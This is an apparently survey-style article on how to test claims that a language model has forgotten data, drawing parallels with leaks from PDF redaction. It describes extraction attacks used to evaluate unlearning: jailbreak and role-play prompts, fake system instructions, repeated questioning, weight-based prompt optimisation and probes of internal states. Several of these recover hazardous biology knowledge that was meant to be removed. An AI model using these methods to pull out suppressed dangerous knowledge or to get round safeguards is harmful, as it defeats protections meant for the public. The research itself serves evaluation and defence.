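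Putting the map in a fixed order hides the sequence of the deleted characters but not which characters they were. The PDF Association's *High-Security PDF Redactions* (2020), a set of slides from the software company Artifex, includes a redacted file whose font map lists characters that no longer appear in the document. The drawn shapes of letters can survive too. In *Re-Subsetting Embedded Font Subsets*, Schroeder (2018), who was interested in reducing file size, deleted a full page of text except for the words "Tell me" and found that the file still had 62 glyph drawings when it needed only six. A list of 62 common characters would be little use for reconstructing a page, but a single unusual symbol or accented letter could reveal more. A more recent poster, the PDF Association's *Legal-Grade PDF Redaction*, includes removing unused characters and font metrics (a font's record of its letter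 widths) among the steps that developers of redaction tools have to consider.

Bland and colleagues later found a leak in Word files that the Australian tests had not looked for. The testers had used Word 2010 and Calibri, the combination of export method and font that leaked the most in the surname experiment. They searched the files for remnants of deleted characters but did not examine the positions of the remaining characters. They had also redacted whole lines, so there was no text after the gap for Word's corrections to affect. Their finding that Word left no remnants in the font map was correct, but it did not show that a name redacted in the middle of a sentence was safe.

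### Defences and their costs

Some people deal with hidden data by printing the document, marking it with a black pen, and scanning it back in. Vrhel (2020), in *High-Security PDF Redactions*, proposed a digital equivalent in which software applies the redactions, turns each page into an image, and builds a new PDF from the images. The software then runs optical character recognition on the images and adds the results as invisible text, so the document can be searched again. Everything in the new file comes from the visible page, so no old font map or letter drawing can survive. The file is likely to be larger, and the text becomes blurry when enlarged.

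If someone scans a document and runs character recognition before redacting it, the invisible text this adds can be as vulnerable as ordinary text. Redacting before character recognition avoids this, but the image still shows the width of each gap. At 300 dots per inch, the 114-unit steps between letter widths in 12-point Times New Roman are nearly three pixels each, so an attacker can still tell many words apart.

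Bland and colleagues estimated how much a name's width still reveals after a document is converted to an image. They tried 235,560 names in each of ten places where a name appeared in court documents. Before conversion, the names produced an average of 2,017 different widths, which is about 11 bits of information. At 300 dots per inch, there were 252 widths, or about 8 bits, so the average number of names sharing a width rose from about 117 to about 935. At 600 dots per inch, the leak was slightly larger, at about 8.6 bits.

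These figures are rough. They treat every width as equally likely, which overstates the leak if most names cluster around a few widths. They also ignore the grey pixels at the edges of letters, which could reveal positions more precisely than whole pixels do, so Bland and colleagues regard their estimate as a minimum.

The safest defence is to replace the sensitive words in the original document before making the PDF. Microsoft Word then calculates its spacing corrections from the replacement, so the deleted name never affects the file. If deleting the text would disturb the layout, the NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) recommends replacing it with a string of As or Xs. The replacement for a short name shouldn't match the original's size, because that would reveal roughly how wide the name was. Bland and colleagues suggest a fixed word such as "REDACTED", which takes up the same space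 whatever it replaces.

This moves the text that follows, and the NSA warns that fixing the layout of a large document can take a long time. It also requires the original file, which an archive or a court clerk may not have. In some settings the law limits changes to anything outside the redaction, because readers need to trust that the rest of the document is authentic.

A publisher with only the PDF can instead use Edact-Ray to round the width of each gap up to a multiple of a chosen number of characters. If that number is ten, most surnames leave the same gap. The publisher must also remove the small shifts Word makes in the surrounding text, because they could still reveal the name. For more protection, Edact-Ray can convert the whole document to a monospaced font. All of these changes alter how the page looks, and Bland and colleagues concede that many users would find them unacceptable.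 Microsoft and Adobe acknowledged to the researchers that the attacks were possible, but when the paper came out neither had made a change that would do much to prevent them.

A publisher that must keep the layout unchanged can only redact more. Bland and colleagues recommend blacking out the whole line containing a name, or at least enough neighbouring words to make guessing impractical. Blacking out predictable words does little good, since a language model may be able to fill them in. Readers also lose text that was never sensitive, which a law such as the Epstein Files Transparency Act may not allow a publisher to withhold.

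## Saying exactly what a model is claimed to have forgotten

A colleague with a staff list can work out a redacted name more easily than a stranger can. Similarly, some people may be able to recover information from a model that others can't. The claim that a model has forgotten X is testable only once the person making it specifies what X is, who might try to recover it, how much access and effort they would have, and what to compare the result with.

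### A document, a fact or a capability

A claim that a model has forgotten something might refer to a document, such as one news article; a fact, such as a person's date of birth, which many documents may state; or a capability, such as writing malware, which no list of documents defines.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between the training data, which a developer can search and delete from, and the patterns that a model learns across many examples. A developer can delete one paper on designing viruses and retrain, but can't delete knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule in the same way. Their example is an image model that is supposed to forget Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted picture of the character would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue might work, but the model would also lose a great deal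 that it wasn't meant to forget.

Claims that a model has forgotten a person also need to be exact. Maini and colleagues distinguish forgetting everything about a person from forgetting the answer to one question, and their TOFU benchmark covers only the first. A developer may also want to remove an attribute, such as gender, from all the records. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) mentions a recruiting model that favoured men because most of its training examples were men. Removing explicit references to gender did not help, because details such as attendance at a women's college still revealed it.

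### Who is trying to recover it

The person trying to recover X may have any of four levels of access, each of which includes the ones above it:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Chat only | Asking questions, rewording them and adding information to the conversation |
| Fine-tuning service | Training the model further on chosen examples, without seeing the weights |
| Full weights | Reading and changing the internal states, and training without supervision |
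| Weights plus an earlier checkpoint | Questioning the older version, or comparing the two |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the third level, and also the fourth if the developer ever published an earlier version. Someone with both versions can sometimes reconstruct deleted examples from the differences between them.

A model can pass at one level and fail at the next. Yoon and colleagues' model passed when they only asked it questions, but failed after a little fine-tuning. A claim therefore has to specify a limit on effort as well as access, such as a number of questions or training steps. It should also specify what the person trying to recover the information already knows, since someone with the first half of a document can use it to prompt the model for the rest.

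A tester working at the chat level may not know whether they are testing the model itself or a filter that developers have put around it to block certain answers. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for Spiderman probably has to be trained on Spiderman. The system as a whole may then still contain information about the character even if the model has forgotten him.

### The retrained reference model

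The easiest comparison is with the same model before unlearning. A lower score shows that something changed, but not how much of the information remains. Random guessing, the baseline for WMDP, doesn't show this either, because a model can beat it without having seen the forget set. The retrained reference model shows how well a model scores when it has not learned from that data.

A model may be able to complete a passage word for word even if its training data contained no exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of educational web text. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document and identified the passages where a model, given the first 25, produced the other 25 exactly. Then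 they deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

Near-copies explained the result. The researchers searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving passages and found close variants of each one that the filter had missed. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage. This cut the figure to about 1% but also removed about 31% of the training data. Many of the passages that still survived were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

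A reference model can also infer facts it was not trained on. Bogen and colleagues describe a model trained on data about many people similar to a particular person, but not on that person's own records. If a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model may correctly infer something about their health. They also show that CommonCanvas, an image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, can still draw him, apparently because its training data included personal photographs in which he appears.

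A correct answer therefore shows that unlearning failed only if the unlearned model gives it more often than the reference model does.

### A formal standard

Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the data are usually random. Retraining twice gives two different models, so the fair comparison is between the range of models that unlearning might produce and the range that retraining might produce. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Guo and colleagues as one of the first to set a formal standard for this, which they adapted from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a result reveals about any one person's data. For every set S of possible models, it requires:

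P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

P(retrained model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model in S) + δ

S can be any property that a tester might look for. Suppose it is "gives the right birthplace when asked", and 20% of retrained models would do so. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other, because e^ε is about 1.105. Between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models would then give the right birthplace. If δ is 0.001, an outcome that never occurs with retrained models could occur in one unlearned model in a thousand. If ε and δ are both zero, every outcome must be equally likely under both procedures, which researchers call exact unlearning.

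The second inequality rules out unlearned models that are noticeably ignorant. If an unlearned model refuses to discuss someone whom most retrained models would discuss, the refusal suggests that somebody asked for a deletion.

S can be any set of models, including those that give the birthplace after a week of fine-tuning. The guarantee therefore covers everything someone could do with the unlearned weights, and *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) shows that it holds however much computing power they have. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, a test that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models can correctly flag at most about 5.5% of unlearned ones. But the guarantee covers only the unlearned model, so it doesn't protect against someone who also has an earlier checkpoint.

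In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested several methods against this standard. They divided some of the data into batches, trained a model on a random half of them, and used each method to make the model unlearn that half. Then they tried to tell from the resulting model which batches it had been trained on. If the unlearning had worked, they should have done little better than chance. They converted their success rate into a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence.

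For a small image classifier, the bound on ε for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set was about 80. At that value, e^ε has 35 digits, so the guarantee is worthless. Another method had an even worse bound, 142.5, although its designers had proved that it met the standard. Their proof assumed that the training loss was convex, roughly the shape of a single bowl, but a neural network's loss is not convex.

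Methods whose proofs did apply to neural networks had lower bounds near zero. These low bounds don't show that the methods succeeded, although high ones would have shown that they failed. One method also had a bound of about zero with its target ε set to 100,000, which guarantees nothing. Either that method forgets far better than its proof requires, or the audit was too weak to detect what it retained.

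### TOFU's test with a single reference model

These audits need dozens or hundreds of training runs, which is manageable for a small image classifier. Maini and colleagues rejected a similar approach for language models because it needed more than 500 copies. Retraining a large model costs so much that developers rarely have even one retrained reference. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Unlearning* that developers sometimes no longer have access to all the training data. To retrain, developers would also have to decide exactly which documents to leave out, which brings back the Spiderman problem.

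TOFU avoids these problems because its reference model needs only a short fine-tuning run. The benchmark's main measure, forget quality, is based on the truth ratio, which compares the model's probabilities for wrong answers with its probability for the correct one. The tester calculates this ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. For each model, the tester then plots the share of questions whose ratio is at or below each value.

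The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality, so higher is better, and the test distinguishes the models when it is below 0.05. Maini and colleagues tested a model that had learned about all the authors and unlearned none, and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the questions about 20 of them.

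A high p-value may only mean that the test had too little data. A test of forgetting two authors has only 40 questions, so the curves can be about 30 percentage points apart before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points. Even with two authors, none of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05. Some models passed with larger forget sets, but those models were useless for anything else.

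The test also does not account for which question produced which ratio, so a model that remembers one author too well and another too poorly could have the same overall curve as the reference. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also changed considerably depending on whether the tester used the original correct answer or a paraphrase. Because the test compares one unlearned model with one retrained model on one kind of score, a pass is much weaker than the formal guarantee, which covers every possible test.

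### Remembering and working it out

If a model can derive something from what it still knows, has it forgotten that thing? In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could derive 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each algorithm, they trained a separate version of each of three open-weight models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, to give readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They then gave these versions programming problems with time limits tight enough to require the algorithm or something about as fast. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm, could run its code, and got feedback on failed submissions from another copy of itself.

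Without hints, the three models between them recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms, which tended to be the simpler ones. With step-by-step hints, the two models that reason at length before answering recovered all 20 at least once, so they had not lost the ability to write the code.

It is not safe to treat the 11 successes as reinvention or the 9 failures as forgetting. One model, Gemma, solved 88% of the Dijkstra problems after unlearning, compared with 52% before. But it still revealed some knowledge of the algorithm in about a quarter of its responses to direct questions about it, so it may have remembered the algorithm rather than reinvented it.

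The failures are just as hard to interpret. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and only prevented the models from writing an algorithm's name. Gemma's success rate on the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two, fell from 93% to zero, even though everything the model had known was still in its weights. The restriction also lowered the models' scores on general coding and mathematics tests, but only by a few points on average. Two of the three models had failed to produce Strassen's algorithm without hints even before unlearning, so their later failure is no evidence of forgetting.

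The experiment lacks a reference model that never learned the algorithm. If such a model recovered it just as often with the same effort, the unlearned model would probably be deriving the algorithm. If the reference model did worse, the difference would suggest leftover memory. Zhao and colleagues considered retraining too expensive, and they acknowledge that unlearning may not be equivalent to retraining.

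*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes experiments of this kind to test whether models can make discoveries. Yang would remove a result together with its "forget-closure": the paraphrases, intermediate steps and chains of reasoning that lead to it. If the model could then derive the result from permitted starting points, that would be evidence of real discovery. But someone has to confirm the removal first. Yang suggests doing this with reworded questions, examination of internal states and light fine-tuning, the same tests that a claim of forgetting needs.

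Whether re-deriving information counts as remembering it depends on what the model is claimed to have forgotten. If the claim is about a document or a person's records, a model that does no better than the reference model has not remembered them, even if it sometimes answers correctly. If the claim is about a dangerous capability, the harm is the same whether the model recalls the instructions or works them out, so the claim should state a limit on what the model can do, regardless of how the reference model performs. That limit applies only to the model and effort tested, since a model that reasons better may derive more from the same remaining knowledge.

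### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its customer service records, and 400 customers later ask it to delete their data. It unlearns their records and announces that "the model has forgotten these customers". A testable version would be:

> We unlearned the service records of the 400 customers on this list. Someone who knows their names may have the released weights, but no earlier checkpoint. If that person asks up to 100,000 questions and fine-tunes the model for up to 1,000 steps on data that contains none of the customers' addresses, they will recover at most four more of the 400 home addresses than they would, with the same effort, from a model fine-tuned in the same way without those records.

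The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator might want different ones. The company can feasibly train this reference model because it has to repeat only the fine-tuning, though it should do so several times to allow for chance. The claim covers the customers' home addresses, but not their complaints or payment histories.

If a tester recovers 30 addresses from the unlearned model and five from the reference, the claim is false. If the tester recovers 28 from the reference instead, the claim holds, even though the unlearned model can still reveal 30 people's addresses. Most of those addresses probably came from the original open-weight model, and the company never claimed that model had forgotten anything.

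## Asking the model in many different ways

Someone checking a redacted PDF usually starts by trying to copy the text under a black box. The equivalent test for a language model is to ask it for the information. This takes little effort, needs no access to the weights, and catches many failures. But a model may answer one question correctly and not another that means the same thing, so the result depends heavily on which questions the tester asks.

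### "Who's Harry Potter?"

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft reported that they had made Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books with about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning. They replaced about 1,500 distinctive terms in the books with generic ones, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", and recorded the words the model predicted next. They then trained the model to make similar predictions when it read the original text. The fine-tuned model completed a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon".

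They tested the model on 300 prompts, mostly passages to complete. A completion scored one point for details unique to the Harry Potter books, a fifth of a point for wizards and other typical themes that the prompt had not hinted at, and zero otherwise. The average score, which they called familiarity, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. They found a few leaks, such as the model including Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. They warned that their tests might miss more adversarial ways of extracting information, and released the model so that others could try to extract it.

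Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) questioned the unlearned model in many different ways in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its familiarity score stayed below the original model's, though it rose somewhat when they used jailbreak prompts or supplied a summary of the series. But on trivia questions with two possible answers, the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original, and on short-answer trivia it did slightly better.

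Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score was unusually favorable to this unlearning method. A high score requires words specific to Harry Potter, which the method trains the model to avoid. But to answer a two-choice question, the model only has to write "A" or "B". In two other tests, which used fine-tuning and probes of the model's internal states, they also found that much of the knowledge remained.

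The evidence on other languages is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows the model correctly explaining who Harry Potter and Dumbledore are when asked in Russian. Lynch and colleagues translated the familiarity prompts into Russian and Spanish and found that the unlearned model still scored below the original. Both results can be true, since a model may know who the main characters are but still complete few passages with details from the books. The original Llama 2 also did poorly in these languages, so there was less of a difference to measure.

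### Rewording the question

Small changes to a question can bring back an answer. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that unlearned capabilities returned when testers put filler text before the question.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The researchers made a Llama model with 3 billion weights forget two authors, using NPO, two related methods called SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had forget quality scores of at least 0.919, which means TOFU's statistical test showed no significant difference between those models and the retrained reference.

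The researchers then asked the 40 questions about these authors in eight ways: role-play, appeals to authority, fake system instructions, direct requests, hypothetical scenarios, multiple choice, step-by-step reasoning and text to complete. One language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. Another scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Before unlearning, the model leaked 87.5% of the time. After unlearning, the average leak rate was 72.8% for NPO, about 75% for SimNPO and AltPO, and 84.3% for RMU.

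A test with only 40 questions misses large differences, so the high forget quality scores are less surprising than they look. Disguising the questions doesn't seem to have changed the leak rate much, since direct requests produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, close to the average across all eight families.

But the leak rates probably overstate how much the models retained. One question asks for an author's gender, which a model can easily guess. Another mentions part of an author's identity and asks how it influenced the author's work, so a model with no information about the author could give a plausible general answer. Gupta and colleagues did not test a retrained reference model on the same adversarial questions, which would have shown how often guessing succeeds.

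They also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 2.95% of responses. But they measured leaks by word overlap with a reference answer. If a model answered in Arabic and the reference was in English, even a correct answer would share almost no words with it. That could help explain why Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all scored exactly zero.

### Indirect questions

A tester can also ask about something that follows from the forgotten fact. If a model has supposedly forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the tester can ask on which continent he held citizenship. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such multi-hop questions, which require the model to connect two or more facts. The questions use six logical structures, including chains of facts, elimination of alternatives and reasoning backwards from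 a false consequence.

The study tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and measured how far accuracy fell as a share of its level before unlearning. For NPO on the 8-billion-weight model, accuracy fell by 71.9% on direct questions but only 31.4% on questions that required elimination. With two of the other methods, accuracy on some kinds of indirect question rose after unlearning.

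Three models, six methods and six indirect question structures give 108 comparisons between direct and indirect questions. In 62 of them (57%), accuracy fell less on the indirect questions. A single kind of indirect question is therefore not reliably better than direct questions at finding leaks, but testing several kinds usually is. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and method, the model kept more of its original accuracy on at least one indirect structure than on the direct questions.

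Repeated sampling widened the difference. When the models had apparently forgotten the answers, it recovered a larger share of them for indirect questions than for direct ones in 14 of the 18 combinations. Some of this may be guesswork, since "Europe" is easier to guess than "France". As with the adversarial TOFU test, there was no retrained reference model for estimating how much was guesswork.

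### Asking again in the same conversation

People often reply to a wrong answer by asking the model to try again. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested the effect of asking again on the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. After unlearning with NPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 24.9%, almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing.

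When the researchers told the model which of its answers were wrong and removed those options, its score rose to 70%. Guessing among the three remaining options would have raised it to 50%. On the questions it had first got wrong, the model chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Pan and Wang used a simpler test. They asked the model to reconsider its answers without telling it whether it had been right, and its score rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. The model had therefore kept a good deal of knowledge, even though its first score was at the level of chance. The effect depended on the model, however. When Zephyr was tested after the same unlearning method, its score rose only from 24.7% to 25.1%.

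Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. The Llama model's score rose from about 25% to 31% when the test questions followed others from the same biology benchmark, and to 32% when they followed multiple-choice questions on sociology.

RMU held up better in these tests, but this was partly because the model had become unresponsive. When Pan and Wang told the RMU version of Llama that an answer was wrong, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, while the original model nearly always did. After a conversation about the biology it was trained to forget, the RMU version's score on general academic questions fell from 55% to 23%. A tester who looked only at the hazardous questions would have counted the unlearning as a success.

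### Questions written with access to the weights

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, compared attacks that need only a chat window with one that uses the weights to search for effective text to put before a question. They also used WMDP, and these are some of their biology results for models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

| Model and method | Direct questions | Best chat-only attack | Attack using the weights |
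|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 49.3% |

ELM trains a model to respond as a novice in the subject would. The three models look equally good when asked direct questions. Neither chat-only attack recovered anything from the SimNPO model, but the attack using the weights showed that it could still answer most of the questions. A company that offers this model only through a chat window might reasonably claim to have suppressed the knowledge against these attacks, but the claim would be false if the company released the weights.

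In most of the experiments, the attack using the weights recovered the most information, but on the ELM version of Zephyr, a conversation that approached the subject gradually worked better. That model's score also rose to 55.8% when the researchers put ordinary biology exam questions and answers before the test question.

The RMU version of Llama resisted every attack but had also lost much of its harmless knowledge. Its score on 100 safe questions that Diamant and colleagues wrote about closely related biology fell from 100% to 26%.

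They also tried an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, but they excluded it from the results because the attacking model kept putting hints about the answer into its prompts. They couldn't tell whether a correct response came from the unlearned model's memory or from the hint.

Their chat-only results look much better than those of Gupta and colleagues, but the two tests differ in almost every respect. Gupta and colleagues mostly asked for written answers about authors the model had learned about in fine-tuning, and they counted partial answers as leaks. On multiple-choice questions, they found leak rates of only 45% to 50% for the three NPO-type methods.

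### Asking the same question many times

Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next word, so each question has one fixed answer. Chatbots usually pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so they can occasionally give an answer that greedy decoding never produces. If an answer appears in 1% of samples, the chance of seeing it at least once in 64 samples is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

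Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed a measure based on this idea. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the probability of at least one leak. To estimate it, they generated 200 answers to each question. If c of the 200 leak, the estimate is:

1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the formula gives the share of all groups of k answers that contain a leak. Calculating this share makes better use of the data than generating k answers once and checking for a leak.

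They applied the measure to a small Llama model that was meant to forget 20 of TOFU's authors. The table includes their own method, RULE, which repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set.

| Model | 1 sample | 64 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 84% | 89% |
| Retrained reference | 17% | 57% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 69% | 75% |
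| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 3% | 4% |

The retrained reference model was never trained on the authors, yet by this measure it leaked 57% of the answers within 64 samples. It was presumably guessing, and the automated scoring may also have accepted some wrong answers. Without the reference model, NPO's 69% would look like an almost complete failure, but it is only about 13 percentage points above the reference.

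An example from the BBC News part of MUSE shows how a model can guess a correct answer. The question is about the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666, and the correct answer is 669. Each unlearned model shown in the paper produced 669 at least once in 64 samples, and so did a model retrained without the article.

RULE has the opposite problem because it leaks far less than a model that never learned the information. This is useful if the aim is to keep the answers from users, but it fails the formal standard, which also rules out leaking unusually little.

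The amount of leakage also depends on a setting called top-p, which limits the model to the most probable next words. At 0.2, the model chooses only from the smallest group of words that together have at least 20% of the probability, which is often a single word. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that more sampling made little difference on TOFU at 0.2, but leakage rose steeply at 1.0, which removes the limit. A developer who tests at 0.2 but lets users choose 1.0 can therefore miss leakage that those users could produce.

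Repeated sampling requires extra care with multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing at random among four options has a 68% chance of choosing the correct one at least once in four attempts.

### Errors in marking

These tests can produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually mark them automatically. The simplest method is to count the words an answer shares with the reference answer, but Qian and colleagues point out that this gives no credit for "soccer" when the reference answer is "association football". It can also give high scores to false answers, because reference answers in TOFU are full sentences and a response can repeat most of the sentence while getting the one important fact wrong.

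Language models used as judges recognize paraphrases better, but they also make mistakes. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, one researcher checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge's decision on seven. The judge gave a score of 0.739 to a response that invented both parents' occupations, and 0.190, just below the leakage threshold, to one that stated the correct fact outright.

No threshold would have classified more than eight of the ten responses correctly. An entirely wrong answer about an author's books had scored 0.189, almost the same as the correct answer at 0.190. The researchers chose the ten responses to cover a range of cases, so these responses can't be used to estimate the judge's overall error rate, but they do show why people need to check a larger number of responses to verify a leak rate.

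The judge's scores also correlated strongly with word overlap across all 1,280 responses. This only weakly supports the judge, because both measures may give a high score to a false answer that resembles the reference sentence.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. For any large number of trials without a leak, the 95% limit is about three divided by the number of trials.

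A rate of 1% may still be too high. Someone who could ask 100,000 questions would expect about 1,000 leaks at that rate. The tester would need about 300,000 clean trials to show, with the same confidence, that this person should expect no more than one leak. If the judge misses a fifth of leaks, 300 apparently clean trials rule out only rates above about 1.25%.

The way the tester chose the trials determines what the limit applies to. If the tester asks one question 300 times, the limit applies only to that question. If the tester asks 300 randomly chosen questions once each, the limit applies to the average leak rate across the questions they were drawn from, and one of those questions could still leak every time. Three hundred rewordings of the same few questions are not independent trials, so they provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would. The calculation also doesn't cover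 an attacker who studies each failed attempt and writes a better question.

A test that finds no leaks doesn't show how the model will respond to kinds of question the tester left out. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) includes prompts that mention both a forgotten person and someone the model should remember, which a test about one person at a time would miss. Even if none of Eldan and Russinovich's 300 prompts had produced a leak, that result would not have predicted the model's success at trivia.

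Questioning can disprove a claim of removal. If the unlearned model gives the right answers more often than a retrained reference model under the same conditions, and the prompts did not supply those answers, some of the information is still in its weights. A clean result supports only a claim of suppression, and only for the model version, kinds of question, number of attempts and sampling settings tested. Eldan and Russinovich had good evidence that their model rarely revealed details from the Harry Potter books when completing passages like the ones they tested, but not that it had forgotten the books.

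## Reading internal states and altering the model without training

Asking a model questions tests only what reaches its output. Someone with the model's weights can also look at its internal states, just as someone examining a PDF can read the objects behind the displayed page. If the internal states contain the answer but the output doesn't, unlearning has only suppressed it. But internal states aren't written in words, so the tester has to translate them, and the translation may add information the model didn't have.

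### Using the model's own output layer

A model's last step turns its final internal state into scores for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer's state, which gives the words the model would favour if it stopped there. Because the model already contains this step, the tester doesn't need to train anything.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used ROME, which edits the weights of one layer, to delete single facts from GPT-J, an open model. They then used the logit lens to collect up to 20 candidate words from the layers, because an attacker may be able to try several answers, as with a password. The deleted answer was among the candidates 38% of the time. With only one guess, they found the answer 18% of the time by looking for words whose probability rose or fell sharply between layers.

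They then changed the editing method to also make the intermediate layers' next-word predictions as uncertain as possible. This cut the internal attack's success rate from 38% to 2.4%, but rewording the question still recovered 28% of the facts. When they used the same defence with MEMIT, which edits several layers, the internal attack still worked 39% of the time.

Some of these successes may be guesses. If the answer is a country, a list of 20 likely words may include the right one even if the model never learned the fact. GPT-J had learned only about a third of the facts in the main dataset, so running the same attack on the rest would have given a rough estimate of how often guessing works.

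### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that a tester trains to read information out of another model's internal states. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, some of whom also proposed the Leak@k measure, used this procedure:

1. Divide the questions and answers in the forget set into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Run the training examples through the unlearned model, without changing its weights, and take the internal states from one layer.
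3. Train a new output layer to predict the answers from those states, starting from a copy of the model's own output layer.
4. Use the new output layer to write answers to the test questions, and score them.
5. Repeat this for the other layers, and compare the scores with those of the model's normal output.

They tested three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
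| TOFU, 20 authors | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Whether the response implies the correct answer |
| MUSE, BBC News | Llama 2, 7 billion | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Word overlap |
| WMDP, biology | Zephyr, 7 billion | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Another language model's grade |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SAM is a version of NPO meant to resist later fine-tuning, and SURE is meant to keep unlearning effective when the model is stored at lower precision.

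For almost every method tested on TOFU, the probes recovered more from the internal states than appeared in the output. On the news articles, NPO cut the model's score for reproducing the text from 56.3 to 0.3 out of 100, but probes at several layers still recovered a significant amount of it. On the biology questions, the outputs of the GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO models scored almost zero, but the probes recovered substantial content.

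One news question was which year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The NPO model output 2004, the SAM model 2001 and the SimNPO model 2000. A probe at layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005 for all three models.

### A theorem about hidden information

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a theorem meant to show that the output can carry almost no information about a secret while the internal state carries a lot. Let S be the secret, C the question and any words written so far, R the last internal state, and Z the next word. The mutual information I(S; R) is how much learning R reduces uncertainty about S, on average.

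Suppose that moving R in some direction v raises or lowers every word's score by nearly the same amount. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the output barely changes. Let ε measure how far the changes are from being equal. The position of R along v is a constant plus μ_S + ζ, where μ_S depends on the secret and ζ is random noise with variance τ². Under the theorem's assumptions:

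I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

N(μ_S) is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_S follows a bell curve. If that variance is 15, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the internal state carries at least 2 bits of information about the secret, and the output carries at most about 0.002 bits.

The geometry is sound, but the proof's assumptions don't fit an ordinary language model. The proof requires ζ to be random noise that is independent of the question. When a model runs normally, the question and the words so far completely determine its internal state, so there is no such noise.

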